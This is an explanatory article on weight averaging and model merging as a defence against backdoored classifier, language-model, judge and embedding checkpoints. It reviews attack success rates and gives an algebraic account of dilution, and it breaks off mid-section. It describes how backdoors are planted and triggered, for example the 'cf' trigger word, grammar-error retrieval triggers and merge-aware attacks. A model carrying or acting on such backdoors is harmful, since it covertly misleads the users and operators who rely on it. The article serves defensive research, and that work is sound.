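# Model merging and weight averaging as a repair for backdoored checkpoints, including embedding models

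## What are a backdoored checkpoint and a merged model?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger the network works normally, so ordinary testing rarely exposes the backdoor. Model merging combines the weights of several trained networks (the numbers that determine what each network computes) into a single new network, with no further training. Engineers adopted it to get better models with little computation. Since 2024 researchers have also tried it as a repair for backdoors, because merging a suspect model with other models of the same kind can weaken the hidden behaviour even when nobody knows the trigger.

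A small company that wants to sort customer comments into positive and negative might download a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, from a public hub such as Hugging Face. A stranger has fine-tuned this checkpoint, meaning they took a general-purpose model and trained it further on examples of one task. The training examples do not come with the weights. The stranger need not be an attacker to publish a compromised model. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can do so unknowingly, after training on a public data set that somebody else poisoned.

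Suppose the company now suspects a backdoor. Most standard remedies require something it lacks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes defences that include cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger and inspecting the trained model. The company has no training data to clean. Trigger reconstruction generally assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern, and one of the inspection methods involves training thousands of comparison models first. Merging needs only a few other checkpoints of the same kind.

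### How a backdoor gets in

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) presented an early demonstration of a backdoored model. Its classifier for US street signs identified a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign carried a special sticker. On the samples a user would check it with, the classifier performed as well as the best models of the time.

An attacker can plant such behaviour through the training data, by adding the trigger to some examples and giving them a chosen label. The network then learns to link the trigger to that label. NIST calls this backdoor poisoning. The attacker can also alter the weights of a finished model directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. The difference hardly matters to someone who has only the checkpoint, since in both cases nothing marks the harmful weights. NIST cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring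 features of the data unless one makes some assumption about the attack.

*Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) gives an example with film reviews. One reviewer complains that it takes talent to make a lifeless movie about "the most heinous man who ever lived". The backdoored classifier gave this review a 0.10% probability of being positive. Inserting the meaningless word "cf" before "lifeless" raised that probability to 100%. Here "cf" is the trigger, and "positive" is the attacker's target.

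### Measuring the attack and the repair

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output. In the film review example, it is the share of negative test reviews that the model labels positive once the trigger is added. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Judging a repair requires both numbers, because a model that answers "negative" to every review has an ASR of zero but gets every positive review wrong.

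The practical floor for a repaired model's attack success rate (ASR) is the clean-model rate, which is the ASR of a model that has no backdoor. This rate is above zero because classifiers make mistakes. When Kurita and colleagues put their triggers into negative reviews, a classifier without a backdoor called 4.2% of them positive. With the backdoor, and with the attacker knowing the fine-tuning data, the figure was 100%. Clean accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 93.1%, against 92.9% for the clean model, so it would not have revealed the backdoor.

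The ASR of a clean model varies widely. Arora and colleagues measured it for five kinds of trigger on each of four data sets, and the average for each data set ranged from 2.1% for sorting news by topic to 42.4% for detecting offensive language. Even within one set of film reviews, it was 3.8% for an inserted-sentence trigger and 41.4% for trigger words that already lean towards the target label. An ASR of 40% after a repair may therefore mean complete success on one test and failure on another, so readers need the clean-model rate to interpret it.

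### Taking the mean of several models

The pretrained network from which fine-tuning starts is the base model. Checkpoints that people have fine-tuned separately from the same base model are siblings, and any checkpoint that goes into a merge is a parent. The simplest merge is weight averaging, which replaces each parameter by its mean across the parents. For n parents with weights θ₁ to θₙ:

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

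If a weight is 0.9 in the suspect model and 0.3 in each of two siblings, it is 0.5 in the merged model. The merged model is the same size as one parent and takes no more compute to run, unlike an ensemble, which keeps all the parents and combines their answers to every input. *Model soups* (2022) reported that averaging several fine-tuned versions of a model often gave better accuracy than the usual practice of picking the best one, and merging was later applied to security.

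The mean only makes sense if every parameter in one parent has a counterpart in the others, so the parents must share an architecture, with the same layers of the same sizes. Normally they must also share a base model, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains why. The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so reordering them along with their connections doesn't change what the network computes. Suppose one network's first hidden unit responds to negation and its second to praise, while another network, trained from scratch, has the two the other way round. Averaging them position by position produces two units that each respond half to negation and half to praise, which is useless. A network with L hidden layers of m units each has (m!)^L equivalent orderings, so two networks trained from scratch will practically never line up by chance.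 Models fine-tuned from the same base avoid this problem because their units already had their roles before fine-tuning began.

Siblings also lie close together, and closeness limits the damage that averaging can do. For two parents Song and Zheng give the bound

loss(θ_avg) − ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (C/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where the loss measures a model's errors, C caps how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Halve that distance and the worst case shrinks to a quarter. For a large network the bound is probably too loose to predict an actual loss, but it does show why nearby parents are the safer choice. Arora and colleagues add a condition of their own: the parents should do the same task, so that a suspect sentiment classifier goes in with other sentiment classifiers, though these may have learned from different data.

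There is a second way to write the same mean, and it makes the effect on a backdoor easier to see. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base. It records everything that fine-tuning changed. Adding and subtracting such vectors changes behaviour in fairly predictable ways: when Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, its toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. In these terms weight averaging becomes

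θ_merged = θ_base + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / n

so the base model stays as it was, and each parent's own contribution shrinks to 1/n of its size.

*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored fine-tuned model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. If five models are averaged equally and one has a backdoor, the merged weights contain a fifth of its backdoor vector. The attack success rate does not necessarily fall to a fifth, because a network's outputs do not change in proportion to its weights.

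In *Dataless Knowledge Fusion by Merging Weights of Language Models*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) expected plain averaging to do poorly when the parents differ a lot, for instance after training on different data. Several other merging rules are meant to handle such parents. Fisher merging takes a weighted average in which each parameter counts more the more it matters to its own parent's predictions, as estimated from data. TIES drops the smallest entries of each task vector, chooses a sign for each parameter, and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE sets a random share of each task vector's entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Spherical interpolation (SLERP) blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, which keeps the overall size of the weights from shrinking.

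### Embedding models and search

A classifier picks from a list of labels. An embedding model instead turns a text or image into a vector, a long row of numbers, in such a way that similar items lie close together. Its training is usually contrastive. The model receives a query, a passage that matches it and a number of passages that do not, and each training step pulls the matching pair together and pushes the others away. For a query q with matching passage p, the usual loss is

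loss = −log [ exp(s(q, p)/T) / Σₖ exp(s(q, k)/T) ]

Here s is the similarity of two vectors, k runs over the matching passage and all its rivals, and the temperature T is a constant that sets how much the closest rivals dominate the sum. The loss is small only when p scores clearly higher than every rival. Most systems compute s as either the inner product or the cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

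Some embedding models can also be used as classifiers. CLIP, the model Pawlak and colleagues used in their experiments, embeds pictures and captions in one shared space. It classifies a picture by finding the class description whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's.

In a search system, the embedding model serves as the retriever. The operator runs every document through it once and stores the vectors in an index. When a query arrives, the system embeds it, compares the result with the stored vectors and returns the k documents with the highest scores (top-k retrieval). The index can be very large, while k is small. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) searched about 21 million 100-word passages of Wikipedia. The top few documents often go to a language model that writes an answer from them, so anyone who controls the top of the ranking can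 choose what the language model reads.

A backdoor in a retriever changes embeddings rather than labels. A trigger in the query or in a passage shifts the embedding so that the attacker's document ranks high. Long and colleagues studied an attack triggered by grammatical mistakes. Queries without mistakes returned normal results, but an ungrammatical question about the actor who plays Hagrid in the Harry Potter films returned a fringed-skirt advertisement that the attacker had added to the collection. An attacker does not need access to the collection, though. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) considers a victim who downloads a backdoored retriever from a public repository and uses it to index clean documents. The checkpoint alone carries the attack, and the document it promotes may already have been in the collection.

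For embedding models used in retrieval, the ASR is the share of triggered queries that bring the attacker's document into the top k results, so it depends on k. Retrieval quality on ordinary queries replaces clean accuracy. The clean-model rate also depends on the attacker's document. A clean model will almost never retrieve a skirt advertisement for a question about film actors, but it may rank a document on the query's subject highly.

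### What a result on classifiers leaves open

Arora and colleagues reported that merging cut the attack success rate by about 75% on average, mostly on text classifiers. That figure may not apply to retrieval, where a model ranks documents instead of choosing among a few labels. A retrieval attack can succeed as long as the attacker's document stays in the top k, and averaging changes the vectors of all the documents as well as that of the query. A weakened backdoor might therefore still work, or it might fail sooner than it would in a classifier. Finding out which requires measurements on embedding models.

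The other open question is whether the siblings share a backdoor. Arora and colleagues allowed the siblings to be backdoored, provided that their backdoors differed from the suspect model's. A shared backdoor, with the same trigger and target in two or more parents, breaks that condition. If three of four parents carried the same backdoor vector, averaging would leave three quarters of it, or all of it if the fourth carried it too. This can happen without anyone coordinating it, because people fine-tune on the same public data sets and a backdoor in the base model can pass to every sibling. Kurita and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretrained weights, and it survived fine-tuning.

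## Does averaging a suspect model with its siblings remove the backdoor?

Averaging a suspect text classifier with several siblings nearly removes the backdoor. With only one sibling, the backdoor often still works on at least half of the triggered inputs. The main evidence comes from Arora and colleagues, who say they were the first to propose merging as a repair. A few later papers used plain averaging as a baseline or adapted it to larger language models.

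### Merging six versions of one classifier

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a small text model that Google released in 2018, on four data sets. In SST-2, the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In OLID, it labels tweets as offensive or not, and in AG News it sorts news items into four topics. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

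For each data set they trained one clean model and five backdoored ones. Each backdoored model had its own kind of trigger: rare words (a text version of the BadNets attack), an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure, a set of synonyms, or words that already lean towards the target label. Poisoned examples made up 20% of the training data. The repair was the plain mean of the weights. On SST-2 it gave these attack success rates (ASR), in per cent:

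| Trigger | Suspect alone | Suspect and one clean sibling | All five backdoored models | Those five and the clean model | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Label-leaning words | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

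Averaging a backdoored model with one clean sibling weakened every backdoor, but not enough, since the synonym trigger still worked on two thirds of the inputs. Merging the five backdoored models worked much better. Each backdoor then had a weight of one fifth instead of one half, and this dilution evidently mattered more than including a clean model. Adding the clean model to the five brought only a small further improvement.

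A company that trusts several of the suspect's siblings can use one of them and delete the suspect. It has a reason to merge when it trusts none of its checkpoints, or when the suspect has learned something the others have not. The merge of five backdoored models tested the first case, with good results.

How close the six-way merge comes to a clean model depends on the trigger. For the inserted sentence the gap is 0.1 percentage points, for rare words 4.1, and for synonyms 10.5. The averages over all five triggers show a similar spread between data sets:

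| Data set | ASR without repair (%) | ASR after averaging six models (%) | Clean-model rate (%) | Clean accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 92.4 / 92.9 |
| OLID | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 | 83.5 / 84.5 |
| AG News | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 94.4 / 94.5 |
| QNLI | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 89.5 / 88.9 |

The mean ASR over the four data sets fell from about 95% to 26%, roughly the 75% reduction that Arora and colleagues report in their abstract. That figure understates the repair, because even a clean model would have an ASR of about 20%. Averaging removed about 99% of the excess over the clean model's ASR on AG News, 94% on SST-2, 87% on QNLI and 85% on OLID. The 50.5% ASR that remained on OLID is mostly the ordinary error of a classifier that often misses offensive tweets.

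The merge worked less well on QNLI, where part of the backdoor remained. The inserted sentence still worked on 28.9% of inputs, compared with 11.7% for a clean model, and the synonym trigger worked on 31.5%, compared with 14.0%. The standard deviation over three runs was at most one point, so chance does not explain these gaps. QNLI was also the only data set on which accuracy fell, by 0.6 points.

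Poisoning 20% of the training set is extreme, so Arora and colleagues also tried 1%, 5% and 10%. Merged models generally had a slightly lower ASR when less of the training data was poisoned. With the synonym trigger on SST-2, the ASR after merging was 26.8% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 32.0% at 20%. With the label-leaning trigger at 1%, merging lowered the ASR by only 6.8 points, but it had started at only about 51%, compared with 41.4% for a clean model.

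The same merge worked at least as well on larger models. On RoBERTa-large, a bigger successor to BERT, and the 7-billion-parameter language models Llama 2 and Mistral, it reduced the rare-word trigger's success rate on SST-2 to between 5.0% and 8.1%. On QNLI, where BERT-base had kept a good part of its backdoors, the success rates of all triggers except the label-leaning words ended between 7.4% and 19.8%. Llama 2 and Mistral were fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

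The five backdoors in the six-way merge had different triggers but the same target label: "negative" on SST-2, "not offensive" on OLID, "sports" on AG News, and on QNLI the label for a sentence that does contain the answer. Sharing a label probably makes the repair a little harder, since every backdoored parent has learned some route to it, and this may account for part of the backdoor that remained on QNLI. The experiment did not test parents that also share a trigger, which is a more serious problem, so it can't show whether merging would repair them.

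### How it compares with other defences

Arora and colleagues ran four other defences on the same models. Two of them, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Z-Defense, were unreliable even though they had access to the training data. Z-Defense removes training examples in which some phrase predicts the label suspiciously well. On SST-2, it almost eliminated the inserted-sentence backdoor (3.0% ASR) but barely affected the synonym backdoor (96.6%), because synonyms leave no single phrase to find. Depending on the data set, average ASR ranged from 35.5% to 57.1% with Z-Defense and from 39.2% to 96.4% with Anti-Backdoor Learning.

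The other two work on the inputs when the model is used. ONION uses a second language model to delete words that look out of place, and it left average rates between 57.7% and 88.8%. It also lowered accuracy by one or two points on three of the four data sets, presumably because some of the deleted words mattered.

DAN was the only other defense with results comparable to averaging. It compares the network's internal representation of each input with those of clean examples and filters out inputs that look poisoned. DAN had a lower average ASR than averaging on OLID (27.2% against 50.5%) and QNLI (3.2% against 26.5%). Averaging did better on SST-2 (23.1% against 29.4%) and much better on AG News (2.8% against 19.2%).

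DAN's results aren't directly comparable with those from averaging, because DAN rejects inputs and doesn't correct labels. It can therefore score below the clean-model rate, which no repaired classifier should be expected to do. DAN also needs clean examples and, as Arora and colleagues point out, the exact numbers of clean and poisoned inputs in advance. An operator would not know those numbers. DAN was also less effective than averaging against the label-leaning trigger, which still worked on 79.9% of inputs on SST-2 and 74.9% on AG News, compared with 47.5% and 3.9% after averaging.

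### Siblings with a different history

All six models in the main experiment were trained on the same examples for the same number of passes. Someone collecting checkpoints from a public hub will not find such a matched set, so Arora and colleagues merged the backdoored SST-2 models with clean sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews and Amazon product reviews.

Merging with a single sibling of this kind could be almost useless. With only the IMDB model, the ASR was still 99.5% for the rare-word trigger and 99.4% for the inserted sentence. The rare-word trigger's ASR was 84.8% with the Yelp model and 78.0% with the Amazon model. Merging with two siblings reduced it to between 22.3% and 53.8%, depending on the pair, and merging with all three reduced it to 13.1%, about the same as the six-way merge of matched models. With three siblings, the other triggers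 also came close to the six-way result, except for sentence structure, which had an ASR of 30.1%, compared with 19.2% in the six-way merge. Accuracy was about 91%, roughly a point below the backdoored models.

The model trained on IMDB was the worst partner, which is surprising because IMDB consists of film reviews, as SST-2 does. The merge weights can't explain this, because the suspect has a weight of one half in every merge of two models. A possible reason is that the IMDB model had less training, since the public Yelp and Amazon collections are many times larger than IMDB. A model with less training has usually moved less from the base model, so it contributes less of its own to the mean.

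Arora and colleagues trained clean and backdoored SST-2 models for 3, 6 and 9 epochs (passes through the training data) and merged every clean version with every backdoored one. The repair was weaker whenever the backdoored model had trained for longer. Merging a backdoored model trained for 9 epochs with a clean one trained for 3 gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 67.3%, well above the other combinations. A defender usually can't find out how long a stranger's checkpoint was trained, and an attacker can choose to train for longer. Merging more models also helped. In 200 randomly chosen six-way merges with mixed training lengths, the ASR varied somewhat but stayed near the clean-model rate.

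The most realistic test used eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face that nobody had vetted, so it comes close to what a small company could do in an afternoon. All eight were BERT-base models made by other people, with no detailed record of their training. Judging by their names, several were trained on tweets and one on poems. Arora and colleagues merged each backdoored SST-2 model with every pair of the eight, which makes 28 merges per trigger. The ASR was considerably lower than for the suspect model alone. For the label-leaning trigger it fell nearly to the clean-model rate, though it was also closest to that rate before merging.

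### When there is only one sibling

The later evidence on merging two models comes from Li, Arora and colleagues (2025). In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, they propose swapping whole parts of networks and use averaging as the baseline. Four of the five authors also worked on the 2024 paper, so this is not an independent replication. They are more sceptical of averaging here than in the 2024 paper, and think it typically needs three to six models to suppress a backdoor well.

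On SST-2 with RoBERTa-large, averaging a suspect model with one clean sibling left attack success rates of 39.3% for the rare-word trigger and 43.3% for the synonym trigger, compared with 4.1% and 12.8% on a clean model. The inserted-sentence trigger fell to 5.5%, close to its clean-model rate of 2.2%. When the second model had a backdoor of its own, the rare-word trigger's success rate was higher, at 56.3% after a merge with the inserted-sentence model, 63.9% with the sentence-structure model and 74.0% with the synonym model.

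Adding a third backdoored model to the merge sharply reduced the rare-word trigger's success rate, to between 5.9% and 10.8%. The six-way merge of RoBERTa-large models in the 2024 study had left it at 8.1%, so on this task three models were enough for most of the benefit. The next section covers why the effect is so far from proportional to the number of models.

Results on film reviews may overstate how well merging works. On AG News, the six-way merge of BERT models had removed nearly all of the backdoor effect, but averaging a RoBERTa-large suspect with one clean sibling left the rare-word trigger with a success rate of 65.4% and the inserted sentence with 56.6%, compared with 1.9% and 0.5% in a clean model. On MNLI, a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, no trigger's rate fell below 23.2%. Poisoning less of the data did not make the backdoor easier to remove. When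 Li and colleagues merged the rare-word and inserted-sentence models on SST-2, the rare-word trigger still had a success rate of 56.3% with 20% of the data poisoned and 58.3% with 1%.

Image classifiers recover more easily. Li and colleagues tested a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with four kinds of image trigger. Before merging, the backdoored models had an ASR of 84.7% to 99.9%. Averaging them with one clean sibling lowered the ASR to about 10%, the clean-model rate, for two of the triggers and to 19.4% for the other two. Clean accuracy stayed near 99%. Many merges of two backdoored image models also worked, with a patch trigger ending at an ASR of 13.7% and a warping trigger at 10.6%.

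The exception was the merge of the patch-trigger model with a model whose trigger was a physical object, where both triggers kept an ASR of almost 40%. The two rates were practically identical to each other under averaging and under each of the two other merging rules compared, which suggests that the merged model responded to both triggers as if they were one. If so, the parent models unintentionally shared something close to the same backdoor.

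### Language models that write text

Unlike a classifier, which can only give a wrong label, a backdoored chat model can produce insults, insecure code or advertising. Arora and colleagues downloaded three sets of such models from earlier work and merged each with one clean model.

In one case, a trigger phrase made the model judge negative or toxic text favourably. Merging lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 92% to 18%, against 15% for the clean model. In the second case, which used models from a 2023 trojan detection competition, the trigger made the model write a particular harmful string. Merging lowered the ASR from 98.5% to 2.0%, and the result varied little across three standard decoding methods. In the third case, the backdoored model mentioned McDonald's in 3.4% of its responses, the merged model in 0.2% and the clean model in 0.1%.

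These results are much better than those from averaging BERT with one clean sibling. The backdoor may be easier to remove in the string test, because the model has to reproduce an exact sequence of words and a moderate disturbance can break it, whereas a classifier only has to lean slightly towards one of two labels. No experiment has checked this explanation.

The merged model did pay a price. Arora and colleagues measured the models from the competition on four ordinary benchmarks, in per cent:

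| Benchmark | Clean model | Backdoored model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 56.4 | 54.9 | 55.7 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 72.5 | 67.4 | 70.4 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 61.8 | 50.0 | 55.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 57.0 | 45.3 | 53.0 |

On all four, the merge is better than the backdoored model but worse than the clean one, so someone who already has that clean model would do better to use it alone. The experiment shows that averaging weakens the backdoor, but it doesn't show a case where merging is the best choice.

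*BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) independently tests merging on language models that grade other models' answers. The reason to merge is more natural here, because developers already average a judge that scores answers with one that picks the better of two to get a single model that does both. Both judges in the experiment were built on Mistral-7B and had backdoors. The scoring judge gave the top score of 5 to 93.8% of answers that contained a rare trigger word. The merged model gave the top score to none of them, and the mean score fell from 4.90 to 1.62.

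After merging, the model's agreement with GPT-4o-mini's scores, which the paper uses to measure clean accuracy, rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. Continued fine-tuning on clean data also cut the backdoor's success rate, to 6.25%, but lowered agreement to 35.0%. With five worked examples of honest grading in the prompt, the backdoor still succeeded 75.0% of the time.

The test used only 80 prompts, so zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Tong and colleagues also tried the repair only against the rare-word trigger, though their attacks using writing style and sentence structure worked nearly as well. Still, the result extends the method to judges that did different tasks, whereas the 2024 paper's condition was that all parents should do the same one. The two judges also appear, from the description, to have had the same trigger word, which was meant to produce a high score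 in one and a preference for the attacker's answer in the other.

A defender who has no suitable sibling model can train one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, argue that several models with the same architecture and task may be hard to find. Their defender instead uses LoRA to train a clean model on a small set of clean examples, less than 10% of the training data, and then merges it with the suspect by spherical interpolation. In tests on two classification data sets with GPT2-XL, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 (7B), the attack success rate fell from 56.7–100% to at most 6.6%. Several of the attacks edited the weights directly, a method that the 2024 paper examined only in an appendix.

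Merging accounts for only part of these results. Chen and colleagues also add dictionary definitions of the key words to every prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger, and their headline numbers combine both measures. Their method also needs data, while the main attraction of the original was that it needed none.

All the backdoors discussed so far came from attackers who did not expect a merge. The number of models averaged matters even more when the attacker does expect one. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 91.67% after averaging two models, above 87.5% with three, and 0% with seven.

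### Does the merging rule matter?

The choice of merging method made little difference in the 2024 study by Arora and colleagues, which repeated the six-way merges with Fisher merging and with TIES. On SST-2, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 23.1% for the plain mean, 23.5% for Fisher and 22.8% for TIES. The methods differed most on OLID, where the rates were 50.5%, 53.3% and 47.2%, respectively. Fisher merging takes more work than the plain mean but was slightly worse on all four data sets, while TIES was slightly better than the mean on three. Accuracy differed by at most about a point.

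With fewer parents the rules come apart. Arora and colleagues already noticed that TIES did worse than the mean when the siblings came from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. In the tests by Li and colleagues with a RoBERTa-large suspect and one clean sibling, the difference was large. The rare-word trigger on SST-2 kept 39.3% after plain averaging and 69.2% after TIES. The averages over four triggers, in per cent, were:

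| Data set | Without repair | Plain averaging | TIES | DARE | Clean-model rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.6 | 28.3 | 42.2 | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| MNLI | 99.0 | 45.9 | 57.3 | 49.1 | 22.1 |
| AG News | 99.8 | 43.1 | 74.1 | 11.7 | 1.0 |

TIES probably performs poorly because of how it handles conflicting changes. Suppose fine-tuning changed a weight by +0.6 in the suspect and by −0.2 in the clean sibling. The plain mean of the two changes is +0.2. TIES picks the sign of the larger change and averages only the changes with that sign. Here that leaves only the suspect's change, so the merged change is +0.6, with no dilution from the clean sibling. With six parents, the other changes can together outweigh a single large one, and TIES then behaves much like the mean. Its settings may also contribute, since Li and colleagues ran it with default values, while Chen and colleagues chose a different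 rule partly because the share of changes that TIES drops requires careful adjustment.

DARE appears to do best on AG News, but its success may depend on which parent the merged model ends up close to. When Li and colleagues merged two backdoored models, the inserted-sentence and synonym ones, DARE left an ASR of 1.2% for the synonym trigger and 99.6% for the inserted sentence. Merging the synonym and sentence-structure models gave 2.5% and 99.9%. In each case, the merged model seems to have ended up close to one parent, with that parent's backdoor intact. If that parent is clean, the ASR is very low, but a defender who doesn't know which model is clean can't count on this. Neither method repaired the model, but plain averaging weakened both backdoors in each merge, leaving 17.8% and 39.5% in the first and 31.7% and 62.6% in the second.

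## Why does averaging weaken a backdoor more than the task?

Sibling models have all learned the same task, but normally only one has learned a particular backdoor, so averaging their weights keeps most of what they learned about the task and only a fraction of the backdoor. Arora and colleagues hypothesized that bringing in other models would reduce the backdoor signal in any single one. A little algebra makes this idea precise and shows why a backdoor can survive a merge of two models but almost disappear in a merge of three.

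### What the parents have in common

Fine-tuning on poisoned data makes two kinds of change to the base model. Some changes serve the task, and a clean model would have made them too. The others carry the backdoor. With t for the task part and b for the backdoor vector, each parent is

θᵢ = θ_base + tᵢ + bᵢ

where bᵢ is zero for a clean parent. If only the first of n parents has the backdoor, the mean is

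θ_merged = θ_base + (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / n + b₁ / n

If the parents' task parts were identical, averaging any number of them would leave the task part at full strength. With n parents, the backdoor vector shrinks to 1/n of its size, as do any different backdoors in the other parents.

Real siblings do not have identical task parts, because each training run involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Pawlak and colleagues compared task vectors from CLIP image classifiers fine-tuned on the same data set. On three data sets, the cosine similarity between pairs of task vectors was between 0.54 and 0.56. For n vectors of equal length with pairwise similarity c, the length of the mean, relative to one of them, is

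√[(1 + (n − 1)c) / n]

With c = 0.55, the averaged task vector has 88% of the original length for two parents, 79% for six, and at least 74% for any number of parents. A component found in only one of six parents shrinks to 17% of its original length. The part of the task vector that averaging removes differs from run to run, so it probably contributes little to accuracy. That would fit the finding that averaged models are often more accurate than their best parent.

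The formula doesn't separate the task from the backdoor cleanly. A backdoor vector also contains ordinary differences between the backdoored and clean training runs, unless the runs match in everything except the poison. Averaging dilutes those differences too, so the argument still holds, but they make the length of a backdoor vector a poor guide to the strength of the backdoor.

### The same result in a two-layer network

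Layers multiply one another's effects, so halving a change to the weights need not halve the change in the output. Li and colleagues worked through the simplest case, a linear network with two layers, whose output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Fine-tuning adds ΔW₁ to the first layer and ΔW₂ to the second. Multiplying out gives

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + [W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁] + ΔW₂ΔW₁

The first term, S, is what the network computed before fine-tuning. The bracket, B, is the backdoor. The last term is a product of two small changes, and Li and colleagues leave it out. Averaging the weights of parents i and j then leaves S unchanged and gives the backdoor term

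B_avg = ½ (Bᵢ + Bⱼ)

If the matrices are replaced by single numbers, with W₁ = 2, W₂ = 3, ΔW₁ = 0.2 and ΔW₂ = 0.3, the backdoored network multiplies its input by 3.3 × 2.2 = 7.26. Of this, 6 comes from S, 1.2 from B and 0.06 from the product term. Averaging it with an unchanged network gives 3.15 × 2.1 = 6.615, which is 6 + 0.6 + 0.015. S stays the same, B halves and the product term falls to a quarter of its original value.

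Leaving out the product term seems safe in this setting. In simulated networks it was about 3% of B, rising to about 6% when the backdoor was twice as large as S. In RoBERTa-large models with backdoors, Li and colleagues also measured it at between 3.2% and 3.5% of B, using two matrices that together determine how strongly each word in a text influences the others. But each measurement covers only one pair of matrices, and RoBERTa-large has 24 layers. If a backdoor depends on changes in several layers working together, averaging would weaken it by more than the factor 1/n.

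The simulations covered 1,000 pairs of networks, each pair with the same S and two different random backdoors. The averaged network stayed close to S and moved away from both backdoors, with linear networks and with three common nonlinear functions between the layers. This support is limited because the distances compare only the directions of the outputs and do not measure how much the backdoor shrank. In addition, fine-tuning added only a backdoor to these networks, so the simulations could not test whether averaging preserves a newly learned task.

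### Why the attack success rate falls in a step

A classifier gives every label a score and picks the highest. Call the target label's score minus the correct label's score the margin. The attack succeeds on an input when the margin is positive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the trigger adds 10 to the margin and the rest of the text, the clean evidence, subtracts 4. Averaging with clean siblings divides the trigger's contribution by n and leaves the clean evidence alone, because all the parents learned to use it:

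margin = 10/n − 4

The margin is +6 for the suspect model alone. It falls to +1 when two models are averaged, so the backdoor still works even though the trigger is half as strong. With three models the margin is −0.67, and the classifier gives the correct label.

Real inputs vary, and some reviews are more clearly negative than others. If the clean evidence follows a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the same invented example gives these attack success rates (ASR):

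| Models averaged | Trigger's contribution | Margin on a typical input | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | +6.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 5.0 | +1.00 | 84 |
| 3 | 3.3 | −0.67 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.5 | −1.50 | 7 |
| 6 | 1.7 | −2.33 | 1 |

The trigger's contribution shrinks smoothly, but the attack success rate (ASR) barely changes until that contribution is close to the typical clean evidence, and then the ASR drops quickly. The rare-word trigger on RoBERTa-large followed a similar pattern, with the largest drop between merges of two backdoored models and merges of three.

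Backdoors with an ASR of 100% can also differ in strength, because the margin can keep growing after the trigger works on every input. The usual training loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so more epochs can strengthen a backdoor that already works every time. If longer training raised the trigger's contribution from 10 to 20, averaging five models would only bring the margin to zero. It would take six to make it negative, so the owner would need five siblings instead of two. This would explain why Arora and colleagues found the repair weaker when the backdoored model had trained for longer. They did not measure how many siblings each length of training requires, so this explanation is an inference.

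Pawlak and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of the curve itself. They added a backdoor vector to a clean CLIP classifier at different strengths:

θ = θ_clean + λb

Adding the backdoor vector, scaled by λ, to the clean model's weights gives the clean model at λ = 0 and the backdoored one at λ = 1. As λ increased, the ASR rose sharply while clean accuracy stayed level. Averaging a suspect with n − 1 clean siblings amounts to reducing λ to 1/n, as long as the siblings resemble the clean model. Because the task does not depend on the backdoor vector, shrinking the vector this way does not reduce clean accuracy.

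The same study also merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones, which corresponds to λ = 0.1. With an ordinary fixed image trigger, the ASR was 0.2% on CIFAR-100 and 0.26% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy was within 0.03 percentage points of that of a merge of ten clean models. Averaging weakens triggers optimised against the base model much less, because it leaves θ_base at full strength.

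### Siblings compared with the base model

Someone who has no sibling might think of averaging the suspect with the base model, which is nearly always available. This shrinks everything that fine-tuning added:

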